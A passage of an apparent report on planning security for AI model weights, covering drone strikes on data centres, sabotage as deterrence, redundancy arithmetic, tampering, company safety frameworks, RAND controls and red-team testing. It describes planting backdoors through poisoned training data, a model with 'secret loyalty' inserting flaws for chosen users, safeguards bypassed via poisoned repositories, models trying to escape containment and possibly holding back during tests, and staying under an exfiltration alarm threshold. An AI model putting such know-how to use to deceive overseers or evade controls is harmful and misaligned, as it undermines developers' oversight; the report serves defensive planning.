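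The outage lasted much longer than the attack. Amazon reported another disruption in Bahrain later in March, which Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) attributes to nearby drones. In April, damage to a second part of the Bahrain region took the whole region offline. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), Amazon announced on 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Engineers were still working on the other two UAE zones, and Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

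Most customers escaped permanent loss because they had backups or had moved their work elsewhere after the first strikes. The Ukrainian company MiroHost had prepared further ahead by reserving capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. As a result, only about one in 20 of its customers suffered when it lost its Kyiv data centre to a Russian attack on 23 September, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*

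In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The data centres held three supercomputers with American A100 chips, which are hard for Russia to replace because of export restrictions. Mint's *Decoded* adds that damage to power or cooling can disable a site even if its servers survive.

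These cases are strong evidence that states at war treat data centres as targets, but much weaker evidence that a state would attack one to stop an AI project. Iran's stated reason was that the American military and intelligence services use cloud services hosted in the region, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026). Iran has since threatened AI sites more directly, including OpenAI's planned Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened American-linked data centres if the United States resumed its strikes. He presented such an attack as a way to cause an economic crisis, so the attacker would not need to care about any particular model.

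An operator can only partly defend a data center against air attack. Stokel-Walker's sources suggest screens around generators and ventilation units, and sensors that detect approaching drones, but aviation law generally forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission. The Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that UAE officials have hinted at building underground, which would add to the cost of already expensive facilities. For most laboratories, an air attack falls outside the design basis, and it is more useful to plan how they would keep working afterwards.

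### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states may sabotage rivals' AI projects to prevent them from succeeding. The first state to build AI far more capable than people could dominate the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so its rivals have a reason to act before it finishes. They also have the means, because large AI projects depend on data centres that are hard to hide and even harder to defend. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyber attacks on training, then attack power supplies or the data centres themselves. If every state expects such attacks, none gains by racing for dominance.

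Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing which acts would provoke which responses and by placing data centres far from cities.

The nuclear comparison has several weaknesses. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not know how close a foreign laboratory is to a dangerous system. Deterrence also needs a line that both sides recognise, and there is no agreed way to tell when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. A government that guesses wrong could start a war over a routine training run, or wait until it is too late to act.

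Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. If the weights, code and staff survive, the developer can resume wherever it finds enough chips, and it will probably spread its equipment out more. Bombing a data centre on a nuclear power's territory might provoke a response far worse than losing an AI race, so a threat to do it isn't very credible. Covert tampering is safer for the attacker, but it can't deter a government that mistakes it for a software fault.

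Mutual vulnerability requires each side's projects to stay exposed, whereas SL5 is meant to make them hard to spy on or disrupt. A laboratory that reached SL5 might therefore push a worried rival from quiet interference towards open attack. But leaving the weights easy to reach in order to reassure a rival state would also expose them to criminal groups.

In *AI Integrity*, a paper about tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (June 2026) consider state sabotage unlikely at present capability levels. They see no urgent race between the United States and China to build general AI, and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. They expect that to change, and cite past attacks on nuclear and industrial equipment as precedents. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, OBrien (2026) goes further and predicts attacks on data centres even in conflicts short of war. Both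 forecasts justify planning for an outage now, because sites take years to build, but neither gives a yearly probability.

### How many copies to keep

Suppose each stored copy of the weights has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year and, separately, a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed. If the copies are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one of n copies is 1 − 0.98^n, and the chance that a saboteur destroys them all is 0.02^n.

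| Copies | At least one stolen | All destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% |
| Two | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Three | 5.88% | 0.0008% |

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, but a saboteur has to destroy them all, so every extra copy helps the thief and hinders the saboteur. Suppose each copy independently has a 2% chance of being stolen and a 2% chance of being destroyed. Adding a second copy raises the risk of theft by 1.96 percentage points and lowers the risk of losing every copy by the same amount. Adding a third raises the risk of theft by another 1.92 points but lowers the risk of losing every copy by only 0.039. The third copy is worth keeping only if the laboratory considers losing the model permanently at least 49 times as bad as having it stolen.

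The independence assumption fails most easily for destruction. If there is a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a regional war that would destroy all three copies, the chance of losing everything rises from 0.0008 to about 0.5 per cent, more than 600 times higher. This is close to what happened in Bahrain. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon as stating that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". An AZ, or availability zone, is one of several separate groups of data centres within a region, all within 100 kilometres of each other. That distance is sensible protection against a fire or a flood, but a drone can easily cover it.

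Theft can be correlated across copies too, in which case each extra copy adds less risk. If one storage administrator can access all three copies, the second and third give that administrator nothing more to steal, and the chance of theft may be nearer 2 per cent than 6.

Encryption makes the choice easier, but the same problem then applies to the key. If one key encrypts all three copies and is kept in one place with the same yearly risks, a thief needs both the key and a copy. But a saboteur can make all three copies useless by destroying the key, so the chance of losing the model is back to about 2 per cent.

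The laboratory can do better by splitting the key into three shares at different sites, such that any two can rebuild it. A thief must steal two shares and a saboteur must destroy two. The chance of either is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184

or about 0.12 per cent a year. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues suggests a similar split as a way to enforce two-person approval. It protects only stored copies, not the weights on a running server.

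### Protections that work against each other

A limit on outgoing data stops copying but doesn't protect against a bomb, and it can make the bomb more harmful by slowing the transfer of weights to safety. In Bahrain, customers had only a few weeks after the first strikes to move their data before the whole region was lost. At the example laboratory's cap of 10 gigabytes a day, moving 1 terabyte of weights would take 100 days. The laboratory would have to lift the cap, which would make theft easier during a crisis, or send encrypted drives by courier.

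The draft SL5 standard makes the same tradeoff. Each isolated enclave that holds weights must be in a single building, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network. This gives a thief fewer routes to the weights, but it also prevents a developer from moving a running model to another site when drones approach. The developer would need to have a usable copy and enough chips there already.

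Emergency erasure puts protection against theft in sharper conflict with protection against sabotage, because a saboteur can set off the alarm on purpose. At 12 hours per restart, a saboteur who trips the sensors twice a week can make the laboratory lose a full day of computing each week without getting past the fence. If the same signal could erase the keys at every site, the laboratory might lose its model to one false command.

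The laboratory can limit this danger by having an alarm erase only the working keys at the site where it sounds, and storing the shares needed to restore them elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues list erasure as one option when somebody tampers with an AI chip, but leave the choice to the developer's risk assessment. For a laboratory that fears sabotage more than theft, a chip that locks itself pending an inspection might be better.

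Theft and sabotage also call for different approval rules. Any guard should be able to halt the servers alone to stop a theft. A bribed guard could use the same authority for sabotage, but requiring two people would slow the response to an intruder. The laboratory could let one person pause a server but require two to erase anything it cannot restore quickly.

Checking a model's integrity can also make the model easier to steal. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to keep a detailed history of training, possibly with a snapshot of the weights at every step, so that an auditor could find when someone interfered. They acknowledge that storing all those snapshots would be impractical. It would also give a thief thousands of nearly finished models to choose from. The laboratory can instead keep a checksum for each snapshot and delete most of the snapshots. A checksum is a short number, calculated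 from a file, that changes if the file does, and it contains nothing useful about the weights. The laboratory could still check the remaining snapshots against the record, but it would have fewer versions to restore.

### The choice of facility rules in the draft SL5 standard

Under the draft SL5 standard, the threats a developer prioritizes determine which of the ICD 705 rules for secure rooms it must follow. The narrow option covers only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys. The wider option also covers sabotage, "autonomy threats" and the theft of algorithmic insights.

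The draft does not specify which construction rules belong to which option, so a developer has to work this out from how each loss would happen.

| Threat | How the loss happens | What the building needs as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and keys | Somebody carries out a drive, copies the file over a cable or reads a leaked signal | Controlled doors, shielding and checks on what leaves |
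| Theft of algorithmic insights | Somebody overhears a discussion or photographs a screen | Soundproofing and device bans, extended to offices and meeting rooms |
| Sabotage | Somebody brings in a tool or device, or damages equipment outside the secure room | Checks on what enters, and protection for power and cooling |
| Autonomy threats | A model gets around its restrictions or interferes with research | No unplanned connections, and shutdown controls that the model cannot reach |

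The facility rules don't define "autonomy threats." The term most likely refers to the misaligned or compromised models that the draft elsewhere treats as insider threats.

The wider choice therefore affects how much of the company needs secure rooms. Soundproofing does little to protect the weights themselves, though a 256-bit key is only 64 characters in hexadecimal and takes about a minute to dictate. Insights come up wherever researchers talk, so a developer that wants to protect them needs secure offices as well as secure data halls, which will affect its staff's daily work.

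Even the full set of rules would leave gaps against sabotage. ICD 705 is meant to keep secrets inside a room, but a saboteur can cut the power at a substation or damage chillers on the roof without entering the room. Extra rules written for AI data centres would be useful here.

The narrow option also doesn't fully match the draft's own aims, which include the integrity and availability of the models as well as their confidentiality. Other controls cover part of this gap, whichever option the developer picks. For example, encryption between sites must reveal changes to the data as well as hide its contents, and AI chips must reject firmware that their manufacturer has not signed. These controls protect against tampering, but a developer that chose the narrow option would have little in the draft to protect it from an attack on its power supply, and should record that as a scope exclusion.

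### Tampering with data, training and weights

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by what the attacker wants from the model. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable, less reliable or slower to run. In model subversion, the attacker makes it serve the attacker's interests. A subverted model might have a political bias or a backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the most advanced form, which they call a secret loyalty, the model would plan on its own how to help the attacker. They do not think current models can do this, but expect that later ones may.

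Crude sabotage is the easiest to detect. A model made less capable scores worse on tests, and a consistent political bias becomes clear once evaluators ask enough political questions. A backdoor, however, can stay inactive throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that adds subtle security flaws only to software for American users, and does so rarely enough that the flaws look like ordinary mistakes.

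An attacker may not need access to the laboratory to sabotage a model. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 learned from this text, and users could then bypass its safeguards. Poisoning early training data is unreliable because the attacker can't control whether the developer's filters remove the text. Poisoning the smaller datasets that developers use to refine a model usually requires an insider, who may be able to study the filters and write examples that pass them.

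Filters would have to be extremely accurate. In one experiment by Anthropic, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. At about 1,150 tokens (short pieces of text) each, that is 287,500 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of the poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, about 290 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to a frontier model's training set of 100 trillion tokens, of which it would be only 0.00029 per cent.

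The attack may be harder than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model of 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times the size of the largest one in the experiment. The attacker would also have to publish 250,000 documents without anyone noticing a pattern. A state could probably do that, but a lone researcher would find it much harder.

Direct changes to the weights are easier to catch. Setting many weights to zero is obvious, and adding random noise makes the model's recorded error jump suddenly. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. The developer can catch this by comparing the checksum of the model on its servers with the one it recorded when it approved the release. The attacker must not be able to edit that record, and the comparison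 should run repeatedly, since a swap could happen at any time.

A checksum doesn't help during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and there is no correct value to compare them with. It also can't reveal a backdoor that poisoned data introduced during training, because the file on the server is the one the developer approved and the checksum matches.

For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, duplicate copies in distant places, and a record of every change. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them. Because none of this gives certainty, they want developers to limit what a model can do and to monitor it in use, on the assumption that it might already be compromised. They concede that all these methods are underdeveloped and that many would slow developers down.

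The paper considers states the most likely attackers, with insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. It largely discounts criminals, who can earn more from stealing weights or from ransomware than from tampering. This supports the example laboratory's "no" for sabotage by its criminal group, at least for tampering. The paper is less convincing when it says that market incentives address availability well. Lost revenue gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary outages, but it did not lead Amazon to design its infrastructure to withstand a war.

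### Attacks that combine the objectives

Some attacks fit more than one column of the comparison, because an attacker could use sabotage to hide a theft. Suppose intruders spend a week sending out the 72-gigabyte compressed copy, then crash the storage servers. The staff see an outage and concentrate on restoring service, and they may wipe the machines that held the evidence in the process. Burglars could similarly take one drive and start a fire so that nobody could count the rest.

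The laboratory should therefore treat any sabotage near the weights as a possible theft until it can show otherwise. Access logs and transfer totals stored at another site would survive both the crash and the fire. A real strike can also lead to a theft that the attacker never planned. If the guards leave a damaged building, anyone who searches it may find drives that still work, so the laboratory should encrypt stored copies even at sites where it expects only physical attack.

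An attacker might also steal the weights and then delete the originals. This would suit a state that wanted to be the only holder of a model, or criminals who hoped to sell the weights back. The attacker needs only one copy to steal the weights but must find and delete all three to deprive the laboratory of its model. Multiplying the separate 2 per cent risks would badly understate the combined risk, because an intruder with enough access to copy a file can often delete it too. An offline copy that no network account can erase would let the laboratory keep its model, but it would not undo the theft. Deletion also alerts the owner, so a thief who wanted to use the model secretly would leave the originals alone.

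Theft scenarios are least able to represent a backdoor planted in weights that never leave the laboratory. The laboratory could limit outgoing data perfectly, keep the model in a locked room with no internet connection, and still train it on text that an attacker wrote. Every server would pass its checksum, and the alarm for stolen copies would not be triggered because nothing had been stolen. The harm would come through the model's ordinary answers, which the laboratory lets out by design. A scenario for this attack therefore has to define the loss as the harmful behaviour itself, such as a security flaw that reaches a customer's software, and begin the attack path at the sources of the training data.

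## How scenarios become requirements and are tested

A developer with a set of scenarios must decide which ones to defend against, turn those into requirements and check that the defenses work. The leading AI companies partly disclose which scenarios they have chosen in their safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks from their models. These frameworks are the closest public equivalent to a design basis threat, though each company writes its own.

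### Attackers that companies include and exclude

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve on a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic set out the security standard for these protections in the May 2025 version.

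Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) matches several security levels to the risk a model poses. In April 2026 the company adopted a new level, Security Level 2+, for misuse risks. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against two further types of attacker.

| Threat | ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Anthropic's advice to the industry, July 2026 | Google DeepMind's Level 2+, April 2026 |
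|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Excludes "sophisticated insiders" | "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" | Adds "insider threats" |
| Criminals | "highly protected against non-state attackers" | "relatively small teams"; for riskier models, "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" | Adds "well-resourced non-state actors" |
| States | Outside the stated aim | For the riskiest models, teams "backed by top-tier states" | Not among the attackers added |
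| Sabotage | Covers attempts "to steal model weights" | "stolen or modified model weights", and sabotage by AI systems | "exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights" |
| Combined attacks | Excludes "state-compromised insiders" | No combination named | Insiders and outside groups named separately |

None of the three documents covers an attack on a power supply or a cooling plant. The companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes that a model could cause, and such an attack would only stop the model from running. A developer needs a separate plan if it also wants to stay in business after an attack such as a drone strike.

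Anthropic's advice to the industry is unusually strict about insiders. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Under such controls, a founder of the example laboratory could not order an infrastructure manager to release the weights.

Anthropic's advice on states is less consistent. It calls for a strong argument that even teams backed by a top-tier state could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. But it expects this to require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is not meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. Anthropic keeps some flexibility by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker. It also excludes any actor subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime. This exclusion makes sense for preventing catastrophes, but it would leave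 a rival company that steals trade secrets out of the threat model.

Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations and has committed itself to much less. For the same models, it plans to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, log all critical AI development work, and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

OpenAI is missing from the table because its list of attackers may soon change. Its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, ties security to what a model can do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, a High rating in biology and chemistry, cyber attack or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

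OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical cyber security capabilities. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September. Its *Path to Astra* explains that a model with this rating can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For a planner, these capabilities make Astra's weights a more attractive target and Astra itself a possible attacker.

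### Criticism of the exclusions and the companies' replies

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. The standard had previously left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company reasoned that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely through a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly affect the risk. The other danger the standard addressed, automated AI research, depended mostly on sabotage by the AI itself.

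The argument about employee numbers is weak. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards, so the number of eventual users depends little on the number of possible thieves. The comparison with jailbreaks is stronger, but a developer can often fix a jailbreak within days and can never recall a leaked copy.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification, and that phrases such as "as appropriate" made it hard to tell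 whether a company had met its commitments. They scored written commitments, so a company could be doing better or worse in practice. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues also object to companies measuring their risk against their competitors'. Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer did this, they could all be equally exposed to the same attacker and still call their security adequate.

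The companies reply that no developer can lower the overall risk alone. Google DeepMind argues that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, in a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments.

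This reply is reasonable for deciding whether to pause development but less convincing for choosing which attackers to stop, because a thief who can get a similar model from a careless competitor still does extra harm by stealing a better one.

### What the law asks developers to state

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about attackers. Signatories must define a security goal that specifies which threat actors their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outside attackers. They must add any other attackers they expect, so a developer has to include states only if it thinks they are likely to attack. The code sets no minimum skill level for insiders, so it may allow an exclusion like Anthropic's.

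Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. The code defines this as research and practice that "goes beyond best practice", as quoted by METR (2025), a research group that combined the code's requirements with California's in a model text. If more developers start to describe their attackers precisely, the others would therefore have to do the same.

California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company, but they can comply without specifying whether the outsiders are amateurs or intelligence agencies. New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian text.

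Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine may encourage vague wording, because a developer could break a promise to stop state attackers but could hardly break a promise of "appropriate" security. The laws also grew out of the companies' own documents, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, so regulators began with what the companies had chosen to include.

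In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, which covers security risk management, among other subjects, for both the EU code and the Californian law. OpenAI kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its internal practices, some of which go beyond what the law requires.

### From 31 attack vectors to 262 controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns the threat from organised criminals and insiders into a list that engineers can work through. It identifies 31 attack vectors that are highly feasible for these attackers, and adapts 262 controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security measures, to address those vectors. Unlike RAND's 2024 lists of measures, it is a standardized framework, which makes it easier for companies to compare what they have done.

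That is eight or nine controls for each vector, although one control can address several vectors. The table applies the same process to the example laboratory's criminal group. The SP 800-53 controls are real, but the choice of controls and the figures are invented.

| Step in the scenario | Requirement | SP 800-53 control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a reader's account | All readers sign in with a hardware key | Identification and authentication | Send readers realistic phishing messages |
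| Reach storage through known flaws | Staff repair serious flaws within seven days | Flaw remediation | Scan for flaws older than seven days |
| Open the weights file | Only ten people can read it | Least privilege | Try to open it from other accounts |
| Send the file out | Storage systems send out less than 2.4 gigabytes a day in total | Information flow enforcement | Try to send a larger dummy file by every route |

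The last requirement shows why the scenario has to be specified before the requirements. The smallest useful copy of the laboratory's weights is about 72 gigabytes, and the group has 30 days, so the cap must be below 72 / 30 = 2.4 gigabytes a day. SP 800-53 contains a control on information flow, but that number has to come from the scenario.

The choice of attacker also determines what SL3 leaves out. SL3 is not presented as a defense against states, and it concentrates on highly feasible attack vectors. In 2024, RAND scored armed break-ins, leaked signals and planted agents as largely out of criminals' reach, so a developer worried about any of these can't assume that SL3 covers it.

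RAND designed the controls for a developer to introduce step by step within six to 12 months. A few developers will have to try this before it is clear whether the goal is realistic.

### A data centre designed against the strongest state

RAND's other August 2026 design, for highly secure inference data centres, starts from the threat of the most advanced state attackers. Inference means running a finished model, so the design does not have to accommodate training. It is meant to keep the weights, the algorithms and the data that passes through the model confidential and unaltered.

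SL3 adds controls to an existing company, whereas RAND's data centre is a new building with a single purpose. Its designers start by leaving out every feature that purpose does not need, from the overall concept down to the circuits. They use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design behaves as its specification requires, for the most critical components and for the rules for passing data between the separated parts.

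A proof covers every input, including ones no tester would think of, which is valuable against an attacker whose expertise is years ahead of the public's. But it shows only that the system meets its specification. If the specification ignores the signals that leak from a chip, a correct proof will not stop an attacker from reading them.

RAND concludes that developers could build such a centre now with proven technology and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. For a model that serves the public, SL3 is the more practical of the two designs.

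### Starting from losses instead of attackers

Both RAND designs begin with an attacker, and any list of attackers can omit one that nobody foresaw. A planner in 2023 would probably not have listed hundreds of a company's own agents breaking into another company during a test. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi similarly objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. He is mainly concerned with harms that models cause, but the objection applies equally to attacks on weights. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks.

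System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, avoids the problem by starting from losses. The planner names the outcomes the organisation cannot accept and the conditions that lead to them. The planner then maps who or what controls each process, asks how each control could fail, and turns every answer into a constraint on the system.

The table applies this to the software that approves transfers at the example laboratory. The loss is that a usable copy of the weights exists outside the laboratory's control.

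| How the control can fail | At the laboratory | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It acts when it should not | It approves a copy to an outside machine | It can approve only machines on a fixed list |
| It fails to act | It crashes and blocks nothing | No transfer runs without an active permit |
| It acts at the wrong time | It starts the transfer before the second person has answered | The permit needs both recorded approvals |
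| It acts for too long | It leaves the route open afterwards | Every permit expires after an hour |

The constraints apply equally to a bribed administrator, a misaligned AI agent and an engineer who picks the wrong server by mistake, because no row specifies an attacker. Covering the engineer matters because threat lists usually leave out honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's exposure of the Claude Code source.

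In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) applied the method to an AI data centre. They described each step of the work and a generic architecture, removed every step and feature they could do without, and then defined how the remaining controllers must behave. They contrasted this with threat-first planning, which in their view mostly assesses design choices already made. They found it helpful to think of the data centre as a factory, with materials going in and products coming out.

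They chose custom machines, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what anyone may bring in. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Having no network rules out all network intrusions, including kinds nobody has thought of. These choices closely resemble the design of RAND's inference data centre, and Comer works at RAND.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. Comer and Young report that executives agreed on a strategy in two days instead of two months, and quote favorable comments from unnamed executives. They do not report comparing the method with a threat-first team on the same problem, or testing the result with an attack. They also concede that the analysis needs subject experts throughout, and a facilitator if it departs far from the standard steps. A list of losses can also be incomplete. RAND's 2024 study considered only theft, and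 a loss-first planner who did the same would also have missed a backdoor, which involves no theft.

The main reply to the loss-first approach is that a laboratory still has to name an attacker to set a budget. A locked cabinet satisfies the constraint "no copy may leave" against an amateur, but there may be no product on the market that satisfies it against a state that can alter chips. Suppose a control costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft by criminals from 4 to 1 per cent. It pays for itself if a theft would cost more than about $67 million ($2 million / 0.03). The laboratory could not estimate either percentage without specifying the attacker.

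RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights takes this conditional approach. It lists 44 attack vectors and five levels of protection, each matched to a grade of attacker, and leaves the choice of level to the organisation. Comer and Young also named an attacker in their stated challenge, which was to secure a data centre against loss from a nation-state. A planner can combine the two approaches by using losses to find the constraints and a named attacker to decide how strongly to enforce each one.

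### Red teams, exercises and audits

In a red-team test, authorized testers act as attackers. Anthropic (2026) lists such tests among its planned ASL-3 controls, with outside experts simulating insider threats and compromised software suppliers. It also plans to stage physical intrusions and to plant fake model weights that set off an alarm when someone accesses them. Google tests its security infrastructure in a similar way.

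OpenAI uses its own models to test the barriers meant to contain them. After the Hugging Face attack, the company began training its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. These testers are easy to rerun and have much the same abilities as the models the barriers are meant to contain. The tests are weaker evidence that the barriers work if a model can hold back during them, which is one reason OpenAI also monitors its models' reasoning and actions.

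A single passed test shows very little. Suppose a developer wants to show that a leading criminal group has less than a 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights. If the real chance were exactly 20 per cent, one attempt would fail 80 per cent of the time anyway. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is

0.8^n

which first drops below 5 per cent at 14 attempts. By RAND's definition, each of these attempts could take ten professionals several months and cost up to $1 million. A large company could afford 14 of them, but its systems would have changed before the last one finished. The attempts would also not be independent if the same team made them all.

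Developers cannot test SL5 realistically because no private team has the money or expertise of a leading state. A developer that claims SL5 has to rely on tests of individual parts, mathematical proofs and expert judgement.

Testers can save time by starting with some access already granted. If the example laboratory gives its red team a reader's account, the team can spend all its time on the cap and the alarms. A pass shows that these barriers held against that team on that day, but not how hard it is to get the account.

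Exercises test people's decisions. The laboratory could tell its night staff that 20 gigabytes have left the storage systems, and watch what they do. It might find that nobody on duty has the authority to cut the connection. Such an exercise costs little, but staff who know it is an exercise may act more boldly than they would with a real training run at stake.

An audit checks whether the required controls exist and work. If one of RAND's 262 controls is faulty, an auditor who samples 50 of them has an 81 per cent chance of missing it. Even a perfect audit shows only that the company did what the list requires. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy is narrower because it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

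The field has no agreed standard for turning threat scenarios into requirements or testing against them. More than 20 leaders and experts ranked security projects for *AI Security Priorities*. They placed specifications for red teams calibrated to particular attackers second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Irregular, which employs three of the paper's authors, sells both red-teaming and auditing and helped design the ranking process. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The recommendation for red-team specifications is still sensible, because passing a red-team test means little unless readers know which attacker the team was imitating.

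### Secret scenarios and outside trust

Detailed scenarios help attackers as well as defenders, so developers keep them secret. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a study whose unredacted version had circulated in the White House, according to its authors. Readers of the redacted version had to judge an alarming conclusion without some of the evidence. Outsiders face the same difficulty when a company assures them that its security is adequate.

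Anthropic has the most detailed rules for handling redactions in risk reports. It publishes a report every three to six months, notes each redaction and tries to explain it. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside review is required if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions would keep an outside safety researcher from judging the report's conclusions. At least one outside reviewer must then see nearly all of the text and publish an opinion, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

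These rules have two gaps for weight security. Reports on less capable models do not need an outside review, no matter how much the company redacts, although a trust that oversees Anthropic can ask for one. The policy also requires reviewers to be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but that is a different skill from judging whether a storage network would withstand a criminal group. The company may divide a report among several specialists, so it could easily add a security expert.

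OpenAI's process is more internal. Its safety advisory group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that all twelve frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

Developers could reveal more without helping attackers. The example laboratory could publish that it plans for an attack by ten skilled criminals with 30 days in its network, assumes one malicious insider, and does not claim it can stop a state. Criminals would learn little from this, and a capable state could probably find it out anyway. The laboratory could also publish who tested its defenses, what access the testers started with, and whether they reached the weights.

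The cap on outgoing data could be public too, because it limits a thief who knows about it as much as one who doesn't. The alarm threshold of 2 gigabytes a day has to stay secret, since an insider who knew it would take 1.9 gigabytes a day without setting off the alarm. An outside reviewer can check the threshold in confidence and publish only whether it is low enough.
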